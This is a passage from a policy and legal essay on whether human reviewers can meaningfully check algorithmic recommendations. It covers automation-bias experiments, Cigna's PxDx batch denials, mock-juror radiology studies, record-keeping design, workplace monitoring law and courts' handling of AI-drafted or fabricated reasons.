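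The objection is even stronger in criminal cases. A 77% chance that a review was careless might be enough for a civil claim, but it falls far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Salabiaku v France* (1988) that criminal law may use presumptions only within reasonable limits that take account of what is at stake for the defendant. In English law, a jury may sometimes hold it against a defendant that he failed to mention a fact when the police questioned him, but it cannot convict him on that alone. Courts should be at least as cautious about a missing note, since the software may have given the reviewer nowhere to write one.

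A missing record can still count against an individual. If a caseworker had a working box, enough time and clear instructions, and her colleagues filled in theirs, her empty box is evidence that she may have been careless. If she deleted notes after a complaint, an adverse inference is fair. A doctor who runs her own clinic and chose its software can fairly face German law's presumption, because she is also the organisation. An employed caseworker should have the chance to explain the gap, and whoever accuses her should still have to prove the case.

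If the agency loses the claimant's case because it could not prove care, it should not be able to discipline the caseworker on the basis of that judgment. The court would have decided only that the agency had too little evidence. To show that the caseworker was careless, the agency needs better evidence than the gap in its own log.

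## Whether reviewers can exercise the judgement they sign for, and how they are blamed

When an agency's log does not show how a caseworker reviewed a case, the agency may still learn something from how reviewers generally behave. If most people catch most of a machine's mistakes when they check carefully, a wrong approval is some evidence that she did not check carefully. If even careful people usually follow the machine, a wrong approval is weak evidence against her, and the agency should not have relied on her signature. Who is responsible therefore depends partly on how often an approval reflects the reviewer's own judgement.

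Approval rates don't show whether reviewers are exercising judgement. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. A caseworker who approves everything has an approval rate of 100%. One who catches half the errors, and never refuses a sound recommendation, has a rate of 97.5%. The rates are almost the same, although the second caseworker has saved 25 people from a wrong decision. For the people affected, the important measure is how often a reviewer refuses a wrong recommendation. The agency can't calculate this at the time because nobody there knows which recommendations are wrong. Researchers can measure it in experiments because they plant the errors themselves.

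### Green's 2022 review and the experiments since

Ben Green's 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveyed 41 policies, compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice, and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. Green argued that the policies also do harm by letting agencies adopt faulty tools and shift the blame for failures to frontline staff. He wanted agencies, before using an algorithm, to show that it suited the decision and that evidence supported the planned oversight, and then to submit their case to public review.

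A mammogram experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues soon gave his pessimism some support. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts that 27 radiologists rated how suspicious each scan looked, with a suggestion they believed came from an AI. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did so 82.3% and 45.5% of the time, so even they rated more than half of the scans incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

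The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it carried. Part of what people call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to a second opinion, which would remain if a hospital or agency replaced the software with a human colleague.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports results more favourable to reviewers. It compared 1,592 members of the general public with cadets at West Point, the American military academy. The public followed wrong advice from an AI in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups more often rejected advice that was right. The study measured how often people follow a wrong recommendation, but not how often they overlook a problem because the system never mentioned it, as the benefits caseworker may have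 done when her summary omitted the warning.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below a 25% threshold, first on their own and then after seeing the AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their estimate to the AI's side of the threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct answer in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not change that 7% rate, though it seemed to make the errors larger. The sample was too small for more than descriptive statistics.

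The 7% is not directly comparable with the radiologists' much higher error rates, which come only from cases in which the AI was wrong. It is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold in, say, 70 of them, the experts would have given up a correct answer in more than half of those. The AI also changed experts' minds for the worse more often than for the better.

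How much reviewers care about the task may explain some of the disagreement between studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays small sums for quick online tasks, and asked them to judge matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker where experts did a task from their own job, and all four studies that did not find it used experts doing realistic work.

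The survey treats this haste as a defect in the older research, since online workers want to finish as many tasks as they can. That criticism is fair when the research is applied to a consultant in her own clinic. But a caseworker with forty cases an hour is trying to do the same as the online workers, and they may be a better guide to her behaviour than the consultant is.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI. This lends some support to Privacy International's suspicion that the extra step needed to reject a recommendation from the Home Office's IPIC tool pushes officials towards accepting it, although labelling data online is very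 different from deciding whom to remove from Britain.

Reviewers seem to help most when they have knowledge that the AI lacks. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to beat both where people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. If an organisation adopts a system because it is more accurate than its staff, having those staff check it may therefore make the results worse.

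Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that catching an error depends on whether anyone could detect it, whether this particular reviewer can, and whether the available ways of intervening work. The earnings match in the benefits case could fail on the first condition alone, since even a skilled reviewer could not see a warning that was not on the screen. They also warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

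Green's conclusion was too sweeping, because some reviewers in some settings do resist wrong advice. His proposal has held up better. With results this mixed, an agency cannot assume that its own staff would resist wrong advice, but it can test them. It could slip 100 false recommendations into the queue over a few months, stop them from taking effect, and count how many its caseworkers approve. If they approve 70, an approval at that agency is a poor safeguard, even if cadets or pathologists do better.

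### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 ProPublica, working with the news outlet The Capitol Forum, raised doubts about the doctors who sign denials for Cigna, a large American health insurer. Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check whether the diagnosis on a claim was one for which it considered the test or treatment necessary. If not, the claim went to one of the company's doctors, who could sign off denials in batches. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off fifty denials took ten seconds.

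At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. The doctors could have reviewed a few claims carefully and denied the rest almost instantly, but the average limits how many careful reviews there can have been. If a real review takes at least thirty seconds, at most 1.2/30 of the claims, or 4%, can have had one, and only if the doctors spent no time on the other 96%.

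One doctor's scorecard showed 121,000 denials in the first two months of 2022. Even without the timing figure, this count limits how long each review could have taken. A doctor who did nothing else for 40 working days of eight hours each would have had less than ten seconds per claim.

Cigna replied on its website that PxDx is simple sorting software that uses no algorithms or AI. It said the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, pays 94% of the claims it checks automatically, and applies only after treatment. Its medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, and a doctor whose claim fails can resubmit it with an updated code. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. The company told the court in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant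 to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that the 1.2-second allegation is inaccurate and would not support the plaintiffs' claims anyway, because its doctors can review efficiently by relying on published coverage policies.

That last argument has some merit. Comparing two codes with a list takes very little time, and if the doctors had to do nothing else, a fast review was not necessarily a bad one. The 94% is less helpful to Cigna, since it concerns claims that no doctor needed to deny. The main dispute is over what the signature meant. A patient who reads that a medical director found a test medically unnecessary will probably think a doctor considered the patient's case, which can't be done in 1.2 seconds.

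Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received such a letter about a $350 vitamin D test. The test had confirmed a deficiency, yet a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on appeal. An outside reviewer then judged the test necessary, and Cigna paid. The company expected only 5% of people to appeal against a PxDx denial, so most wrong denials would go undetected. Timing data can reveal a possible problem even when patients don't appeal.

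The data are more damaging to the company than to any one doctor. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards of the PxDx cases they had cleared, so it could see that they were working too fast to read patient files. It could also use such figures to make people work faster. Debby Day, a former medical director, told Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, that Cigna threatened to fire her if she did not speed up. She found serious mistakes in the files nurses prepared for her. In one, a newborn needed an epilepsy evaluation but a nurse had listed the mother as the patient. Day corrected the mistake and probably prevented a denial. A record of her time would have needed to include such corrections to explain why she was slow.

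Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because, according to Mondaq, they had not identified the plan terms entitling them to payment. He let some of them continue with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition because, according to Courthouse News, Cigna's own rules called for a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. A judge at that stage assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so Drozd made no finding on whether anyone had spent 1.2 seconds on a claim.

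Three of the six plaintiffs could not pursue those remaining claims because there was no record that PxDx had processed their insurance claims. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge relied on a Cigna medical officer's sworn statement that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that these three patients' insurance claims had none. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna routinely failed to disclose its use of PxDx but had no evidence of this, so the judge accepted that PxDx had not processed their insurance claims. The absence of a letter is good evidence only if Cigna always sends one, and Cigna was in a position to know whether it did.

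By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30 October 2026 patients asked a federal court in California to let them represent a class of 3 million people. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. No court has yet decided how long the doctors spent or whether it was enough.

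### How mock jurors judge a radiologist

Few disputes produce two million pages of evidence, and most malpractice cases settle privately. Michael Bernstein and Grayson Baird of Brown University and their colleagues instead asked members of the public to judge an invented case, to learn how outsiders assign blame.

Their first experiment appeared in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. In it, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and the researchers varied what an AI had concluded from the same scan. According to a summary of the paper by AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI, 50.0% of participants found against the radiologist when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% did when the AI had caught it. For the cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%.

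Information about the AI's mistakes changed the verdicts. Among participants told that half of the AI's alarms were false, 48.8% blamed the radiologist for dismissing a correct alarm about the bleed, compared with 72.9% of those not told. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports a similar effect when the AI had missed the bleed too. Participants who learned how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan found against the radiologist a third of the time instead of half. Both reactions are sensible, because a radiologist has more reason to doubt an alarm that is often false, and a bleed missed by a reliable AI was probably hard to see. But a radiologist's defence may then depend on error rates that the provider and the hospital have to measure and disclose.

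The second experiment, published in *Nature Health* on 10 March 2026, varied how many times a radiologist looked at a brain scan. In the scenario, a 50-year-old with neurological symptoms is scanned in an emergency department. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding, and the patient receives a blood thinner and suffers irreversible brain damage. According to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, half of the 282 participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that he had looked both before and after seeing it.

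Of the 142 participants in the single-reading group, 106 (74.7%) decided that the radiologist had failed in his duty of care. In the double-reading group, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did, even though the radiologist they judged had got the scan wrong twice, once with the correct answer in front of him. The difference is almost 22 percentage points, though with samples of this size the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 points.

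The design cannot show whether this was because the second radiologist formed a view before the AI could influence him or because he spent more effort on the scan. A third group, in which he looked twice after seeing the AI's result, would have separated the two explanations. Unlike real jurors, participants did not hear lawyers, see witnesses or discuss the case with one another.

The study's participants also judged only whether the radiologist had met his duty of care, and did not have the option of blaming the hospital. In many hospitals, someone else decides when the AI's result appears and whether there is time for two readings. Radiologists who read only once may therefore be blamed more for a workflow they did not choose, which is a small-scale example of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

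Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading every scan twice takes longer but should reduce liability when a radiologist misses something. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird says radiologists know that disagreeing with the AI will count against them if they turn out to be wrong. This gives them a reason to go along with it, and patients then undergo needless scans and tests. Fear of blame can produce the deference that the experiments on automation bias measure. It also makes the record of an approval harder to interpret, because a radiologist who agreed with the AI may have been persuaded by it or just protecting himself.

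### Testing what jurors make of a missing record

In both experiments, participants knew for certain what the radiologist had done. A real radiologist who claims to have read the scan before seeing the AI's result has to persuade a jury of it. The 22-point gap roughly indicates how much proof of an independent first reading might help the defence. It does not show how jurors would treat a radiologist who read the scan first but cannot prove it.

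A further experiment could test this with the same invented case. In every version the radiologist would testify that he had read the scan before the AI's result appeared, and only the record of that first reading would differ.

| Version | Record of the first reading | What a careful juror should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Saved | The software stored it before showing the AI's result | His account is probably true |
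| No field | The software could not store a first reading | The gap is no evidence against him |
| Blank field | He could have entered it, and colleagues usually did | His account is less likely |
| Deleted | The hospital erased it after the patient complained | The gap counts against the hospital |

Participants would say how likely it was that the first reading took place, and then whether the radiologist had met his duty. They would answer separately about the hospital and the software company, and say who should pay. The researchers would need about 310 people for each of the four versions, or 1,240 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point gap between two versions, which is half the size of the gap in *Nature Health*.

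The most important comparison is between the radiologist who had no field for recording his judgement and the one who left the field blank. If jurors blame the two equally, they are misapplying "not documented, not done", and a judge would need to warn them against it. If they blame the first radiologist less, they already make the distinction that the law ought to make. The experiment would also be worth repeating with groups who deliberate, because one juror who points out that the first radiologist had nowhere to write his judgement might change the others' minds.

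### What the findings mean for each party

The mammogram experiment is the most troublesome result for defenders of personal responsibility, because the law of negligence compares a professional with a reasonably competent colleague. If very experienced radiologists go wrong more often than not when the AI misleads them, a radiologist who does the same may have met the standard of the profession. This protects reviewers who looked and were misled, but not those who signed without looking. The cadets' and pathologists' results also make it harder for a reviewer who had enough time to argue that nobody could have avoided being misled by the AI.

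The case against organisations gets stronger because they control much of what seems to influence reviewers' judgement, including how much work a correction takes, whether staff see the AI's answer before forming their own, and how a reviewer's speed affects her career. An organisation that has never tested its reviewers has no basis for presenting their signatures as a safeguard. One that receives monthly figures showing a few seconds per case is in a worse position, because it has reason to know that the signatures mean little. Results that favour reviewers don't excuse organisations either, because if staff can catch errors under decent conditions, an agency that allows them ninety seconds has chosen to let some of those errors through.

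Dividing responsibility by control requires estimating how much each party's conduct contributed to a particular mistake, which is harder. Suppose the benefits agency plants its 100 false recommendations and finds that caseworkers catch 40 of them with ninety seconds per case and 70 with five minutes. Hurried caseworkers miss 60 errors, and would have caught 30 of these with five minutes per case, assuming that extra time never makes anyone miss an error they would otherwise have caught. If a hurried caseworker wrongly approved a claimant's suspension, there is a 50% chance (30 in 60) that a five-minute review would have saved the claimant's benefit.

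He narrowly fails to prove under the ordinary civil standard that the pace caused his loss, because the standard requires a probability above 50% and his is exactly 50%. A court that awarded damages in proportion to probability could make the agency pay half his loss for the pace alone. Without such a test, the court would have to guess whether more time would have helped. It could not safely assume so, because time pressure did not change how often the pathologists gave up a correct answer.

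## How much of a reviewer's judgement should be recorded

People who expect to answer for a decision want a record that will defend them. The caseworker wants proof that she had only ninety seconds to review the case, the agency wants proof that she looked at the file, and the provider wants proof that its warning was visible. The agency usually decides what is logged, so the log will tend to contain facts that help the agency. A fair minimum record has to include facts that could count against any of the three.

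### Seven fields for the caseworker

| Field | Who can supply it | Question it answers | Entry in the benefits case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI output and version | Provider's software | What did the system recommend? | Suspend; version 4.2; warning that the match rests on a name alone |
| What she saw and opened | Provider's software, if the agency switches this on | Did the warning reach her? | Summary without the warning; she did not open the full output |
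| First view | Caseworker, before the recommendation appears | Did she judge the case independently? | None, because the software did not ask |
| Time available | Agency's target and the software's clock | Could she have read the file? | Target 90 seconds; page open for 70 |
| Open caseload | Agency's queue | How much pressure was she under? | 37 cases waiting |
| Power to refuse | Agency's table of permissions | Could she have stopped the suspension? | Yes; button working |
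| Reasons | Caseworker | Why did she approve? | "Undeclared earnings, matches employer's data" |

With this record, an investigator would soon find that the summary had left out the warning. Five of the seven entries require nothing from the caseworker. The entries for time and authority would show whether she was able to intervene, which is Janssen's question.

The display field is better evidence that a reviewer did not read something than that she did. If she never opened the full output, she almost certainly did not read it, but she may have had the summary open for seventy seconds without reading it. The field matters most when an AI condenses the evidence. In the pilot of a Home Office tool that summarises asylum interviews, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate. The summaries also lacked references to the transcript, which made them hard to check. The Open Rights Group's *The use of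 artificial intelligence tools by government*, a legal opinion, calls for an audit trail of each step to confirm that officials have not ignored the original material. It argues that officials will probably rely on the summaries, because the tool could hardly save 23 minutes a case if they read everything as well.

A first view is the field that takes longest to complete, since the caseworker must study the file without the AI's help. If that takes fifteen minutes instead of ninety seconds, doing it for one case in twenty would add about 560 hours a year at an agency with 50,000 approvals a year, or 5% of the time the AI saves. The agency would learn how often its staff disagree with the system before seeing its answer. In the other cases, the field would show that no first view was requested.

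Reviewers should give reasons for accepting as well as rejecting, because the choice a careless reviewer makes differs between jobs. With the Home Office's IPIC tool, a careless reviewer is likely to accept. In recruitment, they may reject, like the manager in the ICO's example who only glanced at the candidates marked red.

APM's *When the machine decides*, advice from a professional body for project managers, recommends recording what the reviewer examined, what they questioned and what independent judgement they applied. It also warns that a sign-off without a documented basis will not satisfy Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The warning goes too far, because the Act's test is whether the human involvement was meaningful, and a record is only evidence of that. Shoosmiths describe an Austrian case in which the court counted record keeping as one of several signs that a decision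 was not solely automated, along with training advisers to assess cases independently and discussing the results with the people affected.

### Timing data and workplace surveillance

Recorded review times that would help a claimant would also let a manager rank caseworkers by speed. Cigna's monthly scorecards show how easily an employer can do this. A caseworker who knows that her manager is tracking her speed may read less.

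European law limits such monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that Romania had failed to protect the private life of an engineer who lost his job after his employer read personal messages he sent from a work account. The Court told national courts to ask whether an employer had warned staff in advance, how far the monitoring went, what justified it and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

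Click times linked to a named caseworker are her personal data, so the GDPR and its British version apply as well. The agency must state a purpose, collect only the data that purpose requires, tell her about the collection and delete the data when the purpose ends. Her consent would rarely be a sound legal basis, because few employees feel free to refuse. In Germany, an employer with a works council needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor how staff behave or perform. The EU AI Act has banned most AI that infers workers' emotions since February 2025, and from December 2027 it will treat AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance as high-risk. An agency that used AI to search its timing data for careless caseworkers would therefore have further duties.

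All of this weighs heavily against storing keystrokes, mouse movements or webcam images, which reveal a lot about the caseworker but little about her judgement. It does not rule out the minimum record, which needs only two timestamps per decision. The caseworker is also using public power over the claimant's income, so he has a better reason to know how long she spent on his case than her employer has to monitor her breaks.

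However, the claimant may not need the reviewer's name. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer could find out when and why staff had consulted his data, but not normally which employees had done so. The agency could likewise give the claimant the times without the name, and remove names from any figures it uses to plan workloads.

### Private deliberation

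People often need to try out a bad idea before they reach a better one, and they may not try it if others will read the attempt. The law protects the deliberations of judges and arbitrators partly for this reason. In the Superior Court of Quebec's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the judge relied on an arbitrator's duty to keep deliberations secret, which helps ensure that the award reflects only the arbitrator's opinion. American courts are similarly reluctant to question officials about their thinking. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court held that a cabinet secretary should not have had to testify about how he reached a decision.

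A caseworker loses some of this protection once she types her thoughts. The law firm Shoosmiths notes that data protection law covers recorded information but generally not mere thoughts. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a script were the candidate's personal data, and a caseworker's comments on a claimant seem similar. If the claimant can ask to see every doubt she records, she may leave them out of the file, although a tribunal would find them very useful.

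The agency can reduce this problem by asking only for the reviewer's final grounds, not her rough notes, which is close to the judge's approach in *Mehrara*, the Canadian visa case. But this works only if there are real final reasons. If the agency deletes the notes and keeps only a bare log, the only deliberation it might protect is its own.

A decent record can spare officials more intrusive questions. *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) concerned a motorway through a park in Memphis. The American transport secretary had made no formal findings, so the Supreme Court said that the officials who took part in the decision might have to explain it in person.

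Recording a first view intrudes on deliberation, because it preserves an opinion that the caseworker may abandon a minute later. She should be able to answer "unsure", and nobody should treat a change of mind as a fault in itself. The pathologists who changed their estimates after seeing the AI's estimate were often right to do so.

### Stock phrases and what required reasons achieve

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that organisations respond to audits by making themselves auditable. Auditors then check that a system of control exists instead of looking at the work, and the paperwork becomes a ritual that comforts people without informing them. A compulsory box for a reviewer's reasons could easily become the same kind of ritual.

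Canadian immigration lawyers believe it already has. One says in Global News' *Immigration lawyers say automation is partly driving a massive Federal Court backlog* that "canned lines" appear in almost every refusal, with no sign that an officer engaged with the evidence. Another, quoted by CJME, won a court ruling for an Afghan refugee after an officer overlooked some of the refugee's evidence, but the next decision copied the first one's reasons and repeated the mistake. The immigration department says trained officers make every refusal after a full review. These lawyers mostly see decisions that went badly, so their experience does not show how common the problem is.

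Experimental evidence is more encouraging. In a randomised trial in 47 American medical practices, published in 2016, Daniella Meeker and colleagues prompted one group of doctors to type a justification whenever they were about to prescribe an antibiotic for an illness that did not call for one. The patient's record showed the justification, or that the doctor had given none. Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% in this group and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control group, so the prompt seems to account for about seven percentage points of the fall.

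Those doctors may not have reasoned any better. Some may have dropped the prescription to avoid the nuisance of typing a justification, and prescribing rose again in the year after the prompts ended. The safest conclusion is that people make a choice less often if they have to explain it. This effect helps a clinic trying to cut antibiotic use, but it also supports Privacy International's suspicion about IPIC's menu of reasons for rejection. Asking for reasons whether the reviewer accepts or rejects a recommendation removes most of this pressure.

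An experiment that Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 2000 came closer to the caseworker's situation. People who worked with an automated aid showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. But Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, who reviewed the research in 1999, concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thought mainly when people know about it before they form an opinion, do not know what their audience wants to hear, and believe that their audience cares about accuracy. A caseworker whose manager plainly wants the queue cleared may know about the accountability in advance, but also knows what the manager wants to hear and has little reason to believe that the manager cares about accuracy.

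Having to give reasons can also make some judgements worse. In a 1991 study, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to rate strawberry jams. Those who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than those who did not. Something similar could happen to a radiologist who recognises an abnormality faster than she can describe it.

None of these experiments tested benefits caseworkers reviewing an AI's recommendations, but an agency could do so by requiring written reasons from half its teams and comparing how many planted errors each half approves. If the teams that write reasons catch no more errors than the others, they would do better to spend that time reading files.

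The wording of the question on the screen probably matters too. A reviewer can answer "Reasons for approval" with a stock phrase, but "What did you check the earnings against?" is harder to answer without having checked. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* similarly notes that reviewing everything does not by itself record what someone checked and against which specification. To test whether the recorded reasons are specific to their cases, the agency could give a colleague one reason and four files and ask which file the reason belongs to. If colleagues choose correctly only about a quarter of the time, which is what they would achieve by guessing, the reasons do not help identify the case.

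### When an AI writes the human's reasons

If an AI wrote a different, detailed reason for every file, the reasons would look better than stock phrases but would be poorer evidence of what the caseworker thought. She might also think less about the decision. The Superior Court of Quebec repeated an appeal court's observation that decision-makers often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. Someone who signs a ready-made justification may never discover the mistake.

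Suppose 700 of 1,000 reviews are careful, and the reasons the AI drafts are sound in 95% of cases. Careless reviewers sign whatever the AI writes, while careful ones correct most of its mistakes, so 99% of their reasons are sound.

| | Sound reasons | Unsound reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 693 | 7 |
| Careless review | 285 | 15 |
| Chance that the review was careful | 71% | 32% |

If AI-written reasons are sound, the probability that the review was careful rises only from 70% to 71%, but if they are unsound, it falls below 35%. Checking the reasons is therefore useful mainly for finding bad reviews.

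In 2025 and 2026, courts and agencies mostly dealt with unsound records. In February 2026, Canada's immigration department (IRCC) refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French researcher in the immunology of ageing. In its letter, the department said that her work included wiring control circuits and building robot panels, neither of which she had done or claimed to have done. It also disclosed the use of generative AI and stated that an officer had verified all the generated content, according to *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), which draws on the Toronto Star's reporting. The department reopened the file after her lawyer complained. It had said in an earlier briefing note, *AI AND AUTOMATION FOR IMMIGRATION DECISIONS*, that it did not allow generative AI tools in support of decisions on applications.

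In the Quebec case, an arbitrator dismissed a care provider's claim for C$1,225,000 because it had missed a deadline. According to Mondaq's *When AI Hallucinates The Law*, most of the award's legal basis consisted of an article that nobody could trace, four decisions that did not exist and a fifth that was irrelevant. The court annulled the award in April 2026 because the arbitrator had in effect delegated part of his decision. The result itself may have been defensible, since the court had rejected a separate challenge to the deadline. The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI or research assistants, provided that they remain responsible for the drafting.

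Made-up legal authority does not always come from an AI. In November 2026, Canada's Federal Court overturned a decision to strip a man of refugee status because it rested on a quotation that appears in none of the court's rulings. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports that the man's lawyer suspects carelessness rather than AI, and that the refugee board tells its members not to use AI when writing decisions. A false quotation shows that nobody checked it, whether a person or an AI wrote it. allAfrica's *Labour Court Slams CCMA Commissioner for Relying On AI Hallucination* reports that a South African judge inferred the use of AI from a similar mistake by an employment arbitrator, and said that arbitrators must read any judgment an AI finds for them. The arbitrator's ruling was void for a different reason, because insolvency law barred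 the proceedings.

A body camera filmed an immigration agent asking ChatGPT to write a report on an encounter from a short description and several images. Sara Ellis, an American judge, addressed this in a two-sentence footnote to a 223-page opinion about the use of force in Chicago (Fortune, 2025). She wrote that, to the extent that agents wrote their reports this way, it undermined their credibility and might explain why the reports did not match the footage (quoted by WTTW News).

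In the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), the British tax judge Christopher McNall volunteered that he had used AI to summarise the parties' documents and had checked the summaries, but had not used it for legal research. He thought the case suitable because he did not have to decide whether any witness was honest. Readers have to take his word that he checked the summaries, but they can see his judgement in the decision, which rejects parts of both sides' arguments and explains why. A caseworker's three-word reason shows much less of the caseworker's judgement.

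There is no easy way to deal with fluent, accurate reasons that a reviewer has signed without reading. Nevada planned to have an AI draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals for a human referee to sign, cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, argues that the referee has a duty to think, which no machine can perform. He draws on *Tickner v Chapman*, in which an Australian court held that a minister who had to consider people's representations could not rely on a summary of them. The minister's duty came from a particular statute, and a benefits caseworker may have no equivalent. Pasquale also reports the legal scholar Adam Samaha's doubts about "thoughtfulness audits", which would be expensive and would require auditors to define rubber-stamping first.

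A record can partly achieve this. The software could prompt the caseworker to write a few words of her own before it shows her the AI's text, keep the AI's draft, and label who wrote what. The claimant should see the label too, since he may otherwise not know that an AI was involved. Britain's tax authority refused to confirm or deny that it held information about using generative AI on research tax relief claims until a tribunal overturned that position, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI freedom of information ruling sends warning to HMRC*.

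### Records that shift blame onto the reviewer

In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), Power described organisations and professionals who increasingly manage the risk to their own reputations. An agency with that motive might welcome a detailed record if all the detail concerned its staff. It could record that a caseworker spent four seconds on a file but not how many cases were in her queue. The sentence in Adé's letter about an officer's verification similarly presents the mistake as the officer's, whatever the department intended.

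Even accurate data can mislead. A Canadian lawyer told Daily Hive about refusal reasons that carried the same timestamp as the processing of the application, and doubted that a human had reviewed it properly. The suspicion is fair, but the software may save everything when an officer clicks "submit", in which case the timestamp shows when the computer stored the reasons, not when the officer wrote them.

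Recording less would not protect the caseworker, because even a bare log identifies only her. A better remedy is to bar the agency from using her timings against her unless it can also produce her caseload and permissions at the moment of the decision. The statement she signs should also be one she can honestly sign at the pace she has to work, such as "I read the summary and approve the suspension".

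### Access, correction and discipline

If the caseworker has to answer for the decision, she needs to see her own record, both on the day she decides and after she leaves the agency. Data protection law already lets her request her personal data, but the agency normally has a month to reply and may remove details about the claimant. It would be better if she could reread each entry immediately and add a dated correction that leaves the original visible. She also needs a "cannot judge" button that sends the case to someone with more time.

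If the agency is held responsible, the main danger is that it controls the evidence. It should have to stop deleting records as soon as a complaint arrives, give the claimant a copy of his own record, and let an outside auditor inspect a sample. If each party is instead responsible for what it controls, each should vouch for the fields it supplies. Each would also need access to the others' entries, because the provider's record of what appeared on the screen may be the caseworker's best defence.

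There should be a separate rule for using these records to discipline reviewers. EU air safety law generally reserves cockpit voice recordings for accident investigators, unless a competent authority decides that the benefits of another use outweigh the harm. A benefits agency cannot restrict its records that tightly, because claimants need them to bring their cases. It could still bar managers from searching individual records for signs of slowness or carelessness, and let them open one for disciplinary purposes only if a complaint or other outside evidence suggests misconduct.

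The caseworker also needs protection when she does her job well. An EU directive on platform work protects people who oversee a platform's automated decisions from being dismissed or disciplined for doing that job, including when they override a decision. Member states had to implement it by 2 December 2026. The directive covers companies such as Uber but not benefits agencies, and a caseworker whose refusals slow down the queue needs the same protection.

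These limits should not protect a reviewer who knowingly pastes a false reason into 400 approvals. Before accusing her, the agency should check what colleagues with the same caseload wrote. If most of them pasted the same phrase, it should first question the manager who decided how fast they had to work.
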